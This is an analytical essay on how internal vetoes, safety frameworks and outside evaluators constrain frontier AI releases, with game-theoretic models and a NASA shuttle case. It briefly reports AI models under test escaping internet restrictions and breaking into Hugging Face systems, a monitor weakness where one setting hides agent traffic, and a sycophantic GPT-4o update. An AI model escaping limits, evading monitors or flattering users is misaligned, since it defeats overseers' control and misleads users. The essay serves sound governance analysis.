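# Internal vetoes and outside evaluators' public refusals as checks on AI model releases

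## What does it mean to override a check on a model release?

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide who may use each new model, when, and with what safeguards. Some people have the job of objecting to those decisions, either inside the company as safety officers or committee members, or at independent organisations that the company has invited to test the model. Leaders override a check when they release the model despite an objection. They can overrule the objector openly, bypass the objector, change the rule that the objection rests on, or give the objector's job to somebody else.

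### The decision and its paperwork

A model release can be public, limited or internal. In a public release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. In a limited release, the company first gives access to chosen customers or testers. In an internal release, the company's own staff can use the model before any customer does, and this use increasingly includes building the next model. The chief executive or a small group of senior managers around them usually decides whether to release a model.

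A check on public release may not cover internal use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model meant only for internal use may get no outside testing at all, because a planned public launch is what normally triggers the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test got around their restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who could veto only public releases would have had no say over those internal tests.

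Before a launch, developers evaluate the model by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing what it does, to find out whether it could help with hacking, for example, or whether it lies. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting, after which the developer decides whether to release the model.

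Developers define which test results are bad enough to hold back a model in a safety framework, their published rules on which risks require which safeguards before training or release. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other developers followed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explained in May 2025 that the basic promise is to hold back a model that tests show is too risky until the company has sufficient mitigations in place.

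These frameworks began as voluntary, and their writers expect to revise them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company ships to learn from. He approved of this because a mature science of AI risk could take decades to arrive, and he suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and complain less about missing rigour. That seems a reasonable way to develop risk management, but it is a problem for anyone relying on a framework as a check. If everyone expects the rules to change, a leader can change one that gets in the way, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the change was an override or a routine revision.

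Anthropic's first framework is an example of how this can look from outside. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having kept that promise in its original form. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, pointed to an October 2024 revision, and said that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. That policy still lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" of the original promise. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history, but had not flagged it in the history itself. A rewrite like this is an override only if somebody was using the old promise to object, and almost nobody outside the company would have known if somebody was.

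A developer applies its framework to a particular model in the system card, a report published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. In an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 card, for instance, OpenAI wrote that neither of the models covered reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that it had applied the same safeguards as before based on this assessment. It also ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound on what the models could do. A reader can therefore follow the steps from test to threshold to safeguard. But the developer writes the card and chooses how much detail to include, and according to NPR, developers can give little detail about how they arrived at their results.

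An outside evaluator is an organisation, not part of the developer, that assesses the developer's models or safety practices. Prominent among them is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the purpose of such assessments is to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations". On this description, the evaluator supplies evidence and the developer still makes the decision. An evaluator endorses a safety claim when it states publicly that the evidence supports it. The frameworks also leave open whether there will be an outside evaluator. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's as providing for external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI's as providing for it "when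 available and feasible".

This became a practical question in autumn 2026. In September, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, but neither man offered evaluators the power to stop a release.

### Ways of saying no

The weakest internal check a company can have on a release is an advisory objection, a recommendation against release that the decision-maker can legally ignore. Examples include an engineer's memo opposing the release and a nonbinding committee vote. The decision-maker can override an advisory objection just by going ahead with the release.

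A power to delay is stronger. Its holder can hold the model back for a set time, or until a test finishes or an engineer fixes a fault. The leader can wait out the delay, but a competitor who is weeks behind may catch up, and other people have time to find out what the dispute is about. A power to block stops the release until the holder withdraws the objection or somebody with higher authority reverses it. Either power is a formal veto if the company has put it in writing and given it to a named officer or body. To override a formal veto, a leader has to appeal to a higher authority, amend the rule, or remove the holder. If the leader can do any of these quickly and alone, the veto is not much stronger than the memo.

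Outside evaluators have no such veto. Charnock and colleagues list where an evaluator working inside a developer could take a serious concern: to nobody in particular, to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an oversight body such as the board, or to a government body. The list doesn't include a veto for the evaluator. Evaluators can withhold their endorsement, to varying degrees.

The mildest of these is a critical report, in which the evaluator finishes the job and publishes what is wrong. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found, among other things, that changing a single setting would relabel an agent's traffic and hide it from the monitor entirely. Anthropic fixed another of METR's findings, a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, in less than 24 hours. That was a good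 outcome, but it also shows why a developer can accept a critical report fairly easily, since it can repair the named fault and carry on. METR's public report describes no formal process for taking the matter further if Anthropic had declined to fix the bug.

A statement that the evidence is insufficient comes next. The evaluator claims only that nobody could tell from the work it was able to do whether the model is dangerous. SecureBio came close to this with OpenAI's Astra model. NPR reported that SecureBio had agreed to five business days of testing and got four, under a voluntary standard that says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, and that it disclosed both the shortfall and the narrower scope it had settled for. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions, plans to make such statements. Under its terms with OpenAI,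 quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will publish the questions it could not assess. A developer can resolve such a statement only by offering more time or more access, because there is no bug to fix. But readers are used to seeing limitations sections and may well skip this one.

An evaluator can also refuse to assess the model because the time, access or publishing terms on offer could not support a conclusion. The public then learns something about the terms but nothing about the model, and the developer can ask another evaluator. Quitting partway through an assessment is more drastic. The evaluator gives up its access after it has already seen some non-public information, so people will reasonably wonder what it saw.

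People will wonder why an evaluator withdrew only if they hear that it did. To outsiders, a contract that lapsed over a disagreement looks like any other lapsed contract. Charnock and colleagues also discuss a possible "exit clause", under which the developer could block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. Under such a clause, the public record could be the same whether the evaluator found a disaster or found nothing. The term "public refusal" should therefore be kept for an evaluator's open statement that it will not endorse the model, cannot reach a conclusion, or is ending its work.

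The order from critical report to walking out reflects how far the evaluator has moved from endorsing the model, not how much each step damages the developer. A report with one terrible finding could easily hurt a developer more than a polite departure.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for these kinds of dissent in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that people who see an organisation getting worse have two basic responses: leaving, which he called exit, or staying and complaining to try to change things, which he called voice. A safety researcher who writes a memo is using voice, and one who resigns is using exit. A researcher who resigns and publicly gives a disagreement as the reason (a protest resignation) is using both. Similarly, an evaluator who writes a critical report is using voice, and one who publicly walks out is using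 both.

Hirschman argued that complaints ("voice") get much of their force from the possibility that the complainer will leave ("exit"). If managers know that a complainer will stay whatever happens, they can acknowledge the complaint and do nothing. If they think the complainer might leave, they also see the complaint as a warning of a loss. But he also thought exit can weaken voice. His example was the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even though shippers could switch to lorries. The shippers who cared most switched, and those who stayed did not complain. Similarly, if a company's safety staff leave after losing one argument, there may be much less opposition in the next.

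Political scientists later turned the idea into a small game, which makes the conditions explicit. In the game, a government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave, which is worth *E* to her; put up with the loss, which is worth 0; or complain. If she complains, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses whether to leave or stay. The government values her staying at *S*. If she is ignored, she will leave only if *E* is greater than 0. If she is going to leave, the government can keep the benefit and lose her, which is worth 1, or return the benefit and keep her, which is worth *S*, so it gives way only if *S* is greater than 1. If she is not going to leave, the government ignores her and keeps both the benefit and the citizen.

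A threat to resign or withdraw over a model release works only if whoever makes it is willing to leave and the developer would mind losing them. The threat is credible if they would still choose to carry it out after being ignored. A safety officer who cannot afford to resign fails this first condition. An evaluator that the developer could replace within a week may meet it and still have no effect on the release, because the developer would not mind losing that evaluator.

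### A rule for "harder to override"

The same reasoning gives a rule for comparing checks of quite different kinds. A leader overrides an objection when

*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from releasing now, *p* is the chance that the objection becomes costly, and *L* is the loss if it does. The gain is the value of releasing now as opposed to later, after somebody has dealt with the objection. It is not the whole value of the model, unless the objector wants the model never to come out. The loss can be in money, but also in staff, trust, legal safety or time.

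As an example with invented numbers, suppose a month's head start is worth $200 million to a company. Its safety team objects in private, and the chief executive estimates a 5% chance that the objection will ever cause trouble, which would cost the company $1 billion. The expected cost is $50 million, so the chief executive releases the model. If an outside evaluator instead makes the same objection in public, the chance of trouble rises to 30% and the expected cost to $300 million, so the chief executive waits, even though the model is no more or less dangerous. If a rival then announces a similar product and the head start becomes worth $400 million, the chief executive releases the model despite the public objection.

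*G* is the same, or nearly so, for two checks on the same release, so the check with the larger *p* × *L* is harder to override. A formal veto and a public refusal could each have a large *p* × *L* for different reasons. Overriding a veto will almost certainly harm the leader in some way (through a fight with the board, say, or a rule change that staff will notice), but the harm may be modest. Ignoring a public refusal might do the leader no harm or a great deal.

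The probability *p* is the chance that overriding the objection costs the company money, not the chance that the objector is right. A correct objection can cost the company nothing if nobody with power over the company hears of it, while a mistaken one on the front page can be expensive. If the model does harm, *L* includes only the extra amount the company pays for having ignored a warning, because it would have had to pay some of the total anyway. Both figures are the leader's guesses, and a badly overconfident leader will override checks that ought to have held.

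The rule describes what leaders will tend to do, not what they should do, because it counts harm to strangers only if the leader cares about it or somebody makes the company pay for it. Even then, a company cannot lose more than it has. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Beyond some point, further damage no longer increases anybody's *L*.

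### Who can make a leader pay

In an ordinary company, the board has the most direct power over a chief executive who overrides a check, because it can dismiss them. Staff can resign, or tell their friends not to apply. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that this pressure from staff is strong. He says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He is hardly a neutral witness, and he gives no figures. His account also concerns a company's general reputation rather than a single overridden objection. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. "Sometimes" is probably right, because a customer has to hear of the objection, understand it, and have another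 supplier to go to.

Investors raise both *L* and *G*. They raise *L* because a public refusal would be especially damaging in the weeks before a stock-market listing. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes AI companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major listings. Investors raise *G* because they also want the revenue from the new model.

Regulators could in principle impose the largest losses, by fining a developer or forbidding a launch, but US regulators so far have little power to do either. The safety accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls, an outside evaluator and a board committee, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor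 every year to check that they comply with its law, but the audit does not decide whether a particular model can be released.

Courts act last, and they act slowly. If a model harms people and they sue, their lawyers will want to know who inside the company foresaw the harm. Charnock and colleagues note that once a developer has shared board minutes and incident reports with evaluators, those documents may become subject to compelled disclosure, which may make developers reluctant to share them. The prospect of disclosure also gives an objector a reason to put the objection in writing, because a chief executive who ignored a memo at launch without consequence may face serious consequences when a judge orders the company to produce it.

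## Who inside a frontier company can block a release, and who can reverse them?

OpenAI has a formal internal veto over its releases, and it has promised two state attorneys general to keep it. Anthropic divides similar powers among an officer, a board, a trust and seven founders. At the other large developers, the power to block a release mostly belongs to the same senior managers who decide whether to release. In every case, somebody can overrule or dismiss the person who blocks a release, and the veto is a stronger check when that is harder to do.

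### OpenAI

OpenAI's safety framework is the Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. Under it, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group judges which threats a model poses, whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group's objections are not binding, because it only advises the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has picked, who makes the decision.

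The formal veto at OpenAI belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors chaired by Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leaders would brief the committee before major releases, and that the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The announcement left unclear whether the committee could hold back a model if the rest of the board disagreed.

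OpenAI made a firmer promise a year later. It wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must serve a stated public purpose as well as the stockholders. Because OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit and attorneys general supervise charities, the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the nonprofit, not the new corporation. The committee can halt a release even where the framework's risk thresholds would permit it, and a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation gives it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. On safety questions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.

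The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models at other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is probably the best public evidence that an internal veto at a frontier developer has any effect, but Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the delays cost.

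On paper the chief executive can't reverse the committee, but the nonprofit's board can, because the committee is one of its own and the board can narrow its powers or change its members. The board has to tell the California Attorney General before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need his consent. A few other changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, require 21 days' notice, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period for changes to the committee's powers and doesn't require notice of changes to its membership. It mentions Kolter only as the chair at the time of the restructuring. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's Attorney General also gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". That could cover replacing the whole committee, though this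 reading is open to dispute.

The nonprofit's board is also closely tied to the corporation. Not For Private Gain reported that, as of September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had promised both states that it would name a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, but after ten months it had not done so. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. A chief executive who wanted to remove the veto would therefore need to persuade directors who, except for Kolter, are also accountable for the corporation's results.

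If the chief executive ignored a halt, the nonprofit could replace the corporation's directors, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's old board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

OpenAI's written rules have been changing too. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for models at the "critical" capability level, because OpenAI planned to write them before any model got there. By early September 2026 the company had designated Astra as critical in cyber operations but had not written them. It had promised on 18 August to update the framework and had slowed some training in the meantime. In May it had also published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a European code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, this document omits the rule that development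 stops at the critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the second framework, but the advisory group's role rests on the first, which OpenAI can rewrite as it likes.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework makes an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for seeing that the company follows it. In the October 2024 version, the officer's duties included approving decisions to train or deploy a model, and the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of the framework, describes the company's governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones.

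An officer who must approve a deployment has a formal veto, even if the chief executive can replace that officer. In practice, who the officer is may matter more than the formal power. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, in October 2024. A chief executive would find it much harder to replace a co-founder than an employee hired for the role, but Kaplan's successor would not inherit that protection.

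In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the rules that an objector inside the company can point to. Until then, it had committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That may well be right, but an officer who could once say "this release breaks our rule" now often has to say "I don't find this argument for safety strong enough", which a chief executive can dispute. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but its leaders already had that freedom, and the clarification gives an objector no new grounds for blocking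 a release.

The same rewrite did create some new approvals. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess its models' dangers and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. In some reports, the company justifies going ahead partly with a marginal risk assessment, which estimates how much risk its model adds to what other developers' models already create. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve these reports, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The trustees are outsiders with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

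In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counted these "veto points" among the most important commitments. He also pointed out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything ultimately depends on trust in the company.

The trust's other power is harder to take away because it is part of the company's charter. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of stock. The seven co-founders will together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors will get one vote per share and, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, will never be able to outvote the founders.

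None of this lets the trust stop a particular launch directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive either. It would have to elect directors who would do it. Electing directors gives the trust serious power over the company's direction, but a trustee who learns of a bad launch three days beforehand will struggle to use that power in time.

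Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees will receive their own class of stock, which votes only on limited matters. If he is right, founders who wanted to get rid of the trust would need the votes of the staff, who are also the people most likely to resign over it. That would make the trust harder to override than a board committee that the directors can reshape themselves. It would be much less of an obstacle if the staff, many of whom own shares, also wanted the release.

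Anthropic's directors also decide under a looser rule than OpenAI's. They have to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its public purpose. They may therefore count profit as one reason to approve a risky release, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do. I doubt this difference decides many cases, because a director who wants a release can nearly always find a reason tied to the mission, such as staying at the frontier to do safety research there.

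Mowshowitz took from the filing that Anthropic will embed outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but will adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals for slowing frontier AI development only if the whole industry does. Investors therefore know about the plan for embedded evaluators.

### Everyone else

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published shorter rules on who decides. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 required a safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough, before the general release of any model that had reached a critical capability level. A corporate governance body had to find the safety case adequate, and the framework gave several of Google's internal councils as examples of such a body. Microsoft's executive officers, or their delegates, made the final decision after receiving the test results and a recommendation. At Meta, a leadership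 team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. xAI said in a draft that it intended to name "risk owners" who would be responsible for particular risks, but that role does not include a veto.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Who can overrule or replace the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board, with notice to the states |
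| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer; the board and trust for some Risk Reports | The board, for the officer; founders with employees, for the trust |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | Internal councils | The same councils | Google's senior management |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who test the model | Executive officers or delegates | The same officers | The chief executive |
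| Meta (2025) | Reviewers from several teams | A leadership team | The same team | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes |
| xAI (2025 draft) | "Risk owners" | Not specified | Nobody named | Not specified |

In the lower four rows, nobody independent of management has a veto. A council of senior staff can resist management, but its members' jobs and bonuses depend on the people they would be refusing.

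*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this companies put in writing. It scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores came with a quotation from the framework and a reason. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

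The scores for independent oversight were especially low. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar post in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning something close to it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also complained that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

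These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a powerful safety chief could score badly because its framework is vague, while a detailed description of a safety officer would earn a good score even if everybody ignored that officer. The authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and one of them, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark, so the companies might fairly object to the choice of criteria. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. Still, the newness of AI is a weak excuse for the low governance scores, because a company can write down who can block a launch without any scientific breakthrough. A company that had adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%.

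### Authority follows information

Even a clearly written veto may not give its holder much control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Real authority tends to go to whoever knows most about the choice. A superior who knows little about a proposal will usually accept the recommendation of a subordinate who knows a lot, provided the two want roughly similar things.

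A simplified version of their model shows how far this can go. Suppose a committee has the right to decide on every release, and in a fraction *E* of cases it learns enough to form its own view. Managers learn enough in a fraction *e* of cases. When the committee has no view of its own, it accepts what informed managers recommend. The managers then effectively decide in

(1 − *E*) × *e*

of all cases. If the committee understands 20% of releases and the managers understand 90%, the managers effectively decide 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them, although they have no right to decide any. If the committee gets its own staff and comes to understand 70%, the managers' share falls to 27%.

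OpenAI's committee looks rather like the first case. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anybody to help them oversee the corporation. On 27 June, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Nothing public shows whether anybody told the committee. If nobody did, the responders held the real authority over those evaluations, whatever powers the committee had on paper.

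OpenAI's agreement with California contains some remedies for this. Kolter can attend every meeting of the corporation's board and receives everything the directors regularly receive. The corporation must also lend the nonprofit the staff and models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. So the committee could probably have a technical staff if the board asked for one. But Kolter's access to what directors regularly receive doesn't guarantee that he would see a responder's judgement from 27 June, because somebody would have to decide to put it in a board paper.

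The difference between a power to halt and a right of approval also matters when nobody on the committee understands a model. If the committee can only halt a release, the release goes ahead unless a member objects, and an uninformed member has few grounds to object. A committee whose approval is required can delay the release by saying it isn't ready to decide. Kolter's account of delays that began as requests for data suggests that OpenAI's approval right works this way at least some of the time.

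Information can also give influence to people who have no formal power. A busy chief executive will often follow the Safety Advisory Group because its members have read the test results. But Aghion and Tirole found that the more often a superior overrules a subordinate, the less reason the subordinate has to investigate. If the chief executive overrules the group half the time, an hour of investigation is worth roughly half as much to its members, and they will probably do less of it. The chief executive will then hear fewer objections and may conclude that the models are getting safer.

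### A veto on loan

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that a boss who lets a subordinate make a decision can always take it back if the boss dislikes the result. Courts generally won't intervene, because they leave a company's internal decisions to the company. The subordinate keeps the right to decide only as long as the boss gains more from keeping the promise to delegate than from breaking it.

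Suppose a chief executive promises to respect a safety officer's "no". Keeping this promise is worth 10 to the chief executive at each later release, because the officer goes on giving honest warnings and the safety staff stay. Breaking it once ends the arrangement for good. Suppose also that the chief executive discounts the future at 0.8, which means that a benefit at the next release counts for 0.8 of the same benefit today, a benefit at the release after that for 0.64, and so on. The promise is then worth

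10 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 10 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40.

If the officer objects to a release that is worth 60 to the chief executive, the chief executive breaks the promise. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 10 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 90, so the chief executive keeps it. Keeping and breaking the promise are worth the same at a discount factor of 6/7, or about 0.86. In the earlier rule, *G* is 60, *L* is 40 in the first case and 90 in the second, and *p* is 1 because the officer will certainly notice.

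The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next release at which the promise matters. A chief executive with a discount factor of 0.9 from impatience alone may also see a one-in-nine chance that the arrangement will end, for example because a rival wins the market or the board appoints somebody else. The effective factor is then 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, which is too low for the promise to hold. A leader who believes that the next model or two will settle the race to advanced AI would find it even harder to keep such a promise.

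A safety officer who is known to forgive is easier to override, because the chief executive may lose less by breaking the promise than the example assumes. If the officer stops cooperating for three releases and then goes back to work as before, the chief executive loses only 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 24, and even the patient chief executive breaks the promise.

A borrowed veto therefore also fails first on the biggest releases. At a discount factor of 0.8, the chief executive honours every objection to a release worth less than 40. The officer could win a dozen such objections and look powerful. The two delays that OpenAI's committee obtained without pushback may have been wins of this kind. They are a good sign, but weak evidence of what would happen if the committee tried to hold back a flagship model while Anthropic was launching one.

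### When somebody outside can enforce the veto

An outside enforcer can change the calculation by raising the loss, as a fine does, or by reducing the gain. The impatient chief executive in the example gains 60 and loses 40, so an expected fine of more than 20 would protect the veto. Real fines may be far too small for this. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB 53, a developer that violates its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For the invented company whose head start was worth $200 million, a $1 million fine, even if certain, would equal only 0.5 per cent of that gain.

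The possibility of a court order stopping the release reduces the expected gain. If there is a 50% chance that a court will stop the launch before the company earns anything from it, the expected gain falls from 60 to 30. That is less than the 40 that the promise is worth, so the chief executive honours the objection. But this works only if the court acts quickly. If the head start lasts two months and the court takes six, the company will have had nearly all of the benefit before it loses the case.

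OpenAI's agreement with California has some of this force. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes under it, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore can't quietly revoke the committee's authority the way a chief executive can revoke an officer's. But if the corporation ignored a halt, someone would still have to go to court. The Attorney General could, if his office heard about it and thought the case worth the political trouble. The nonprofit could also try to enforce its contract with the corporation, but all its directors except Kolter would then be suing a company on whose board they sit.

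The agreement also protects the committee's right to say no, but it doesn't make the committee likely to use that right. A board that wanted fewer objections could appoint more agreeable members without changing the committee's authority. If those members approved everything, the Attorney General would have to show that they had considered something other than the mission, which would be very hard to prove from the minutes.

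Anthropic's charter protects the trust's power to choose directors, but the trust's power to approve certain Risk Reports depends on a voluntary policy. The approval power, which bears directly on releases, is therefore easier to take away. Putting it in the charter would make it much more durable, but also harder for the company to fix if it turned out to be badly designed.

A regulator that could block releases by every developer would reduce the gain from releasing early, which no company can do through its own charter. Much of that gain comes from being ahead of rivals. If rivals had to meet the same standard, a release worth 60 might be worth only 30 more than the same release after a delay, and even the impatient chief executive would wait. Anthropic concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are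 adequate. For now, some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are keeping to the same standard.

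## What does a leader pay for overriding an internal objector?

No court or regulator enforces most internal objections, so what a leader loses by overriding one depends mainly on who finds out. Leaders have some control over who does, because they can choose how to override.

| Way to override | Who learns of it at the time | What the leader mainly risks |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule openly | The objector, everybody in the meeting, anybody who later reads the minutes | Extra blame if the objector proves right |
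| Skip the review | The few people who knew that a review was due | The trust of the board and senior staff, if they find out |
| Redefine what needs review | Anybody who compares the old rule with the new one | Criticism from specialists |
| Reorganise the reviewers | All staff, and usually the press | Departures, and weaker objections later |
| Dismiss the objector | All staff, the press, and outsiders who worked with the objector | Silence from the colleagues who stay |

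### An open override at NASA

On 4 July 2006, NASA launched the space shuttle *Discovery* on mission STS-121, although the agency's chief engineer and head of safety had both recorded "no-go".

They were worried that insulating foam would break off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. In 2003 a falling piece had made a hole in the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke apart on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. On the next shuttle flight, in July 2005, the tank shed another large piece, which missed the shuttle. NASA then removed the long foam ramp that this piece had come from, but it left the "ice frost ramps", smaller lumps of foam over the brackets that hold pipes to the tank. These could break off too.

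At the flight readiness review in June 2006, Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, wanted NASA to redesign the smaller ramps before the shuttle flew again. The shuttle's managers wanted to launch because they had just made a big change to the tank and preferred to see how it flew before making another. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard both sides and agreed with the managers. He was also concerned about the schedule, because NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010 and needed it to finish building the International Space Station. A long delay would have squeezed the remaining flights together, and Griffin thought that rushing them would also be dangerous.

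Neither Scolese nor O'Connor took the matter further. Griffin ran the agency and had already heard their objections, so they could only have gone to the White House, Congress or the press. They also agreed with him that the foam threatened the vehicle much more than the crew, because the astronauts could inspect the heat shield in orbit and, if they found serious damage, shelter on the space station until another shuttle came for them. An administrator can reasonably risk a vehicle, even a very expensive one, and they said publicly that they could accept the decision.

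This meant that overriding the objectors did Griffin little harm. He had to explain himself to reporters, but the two objectors also told them why they were not trying to stop the launch. Nobody resigned, and both men kept their jobs. Scolese later rose to acting administrator, so other engineers had no reason to think that a recorded "no-go" would end a career. *Discovery* landed safely on 17 July.

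The safe landing of STS-121 greatly limited the consequences for Griffin. He had said that he would want to end the shuttle programme if NASA lost another orbiter, and investigators of such a loss would have started with the two "no-go" entries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the awkward press conferences did him 1 unit of harm, and that losing the orbiter after a recorded warning would have done him 200 units more than losing it without one. At a 1% chance of loss, the override does him 1 + 0.01 × 200 = 3 units of harm on average, but the actual harm is 1 unit if the orbiter lands safely and 201 if it is lost. STS-121 alone is therefore poor evidence of how much open overrides harm leaders on average.

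AI companies will also find it hard to copy the conditions that satisfied the objectors. NASA had a fallback to protect the astronauts at risk, who knew about the foam. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what the model did in the meantime, and the public has usually not agreed to the risk.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had to withdraw the update and began rolling it back on 28 April.

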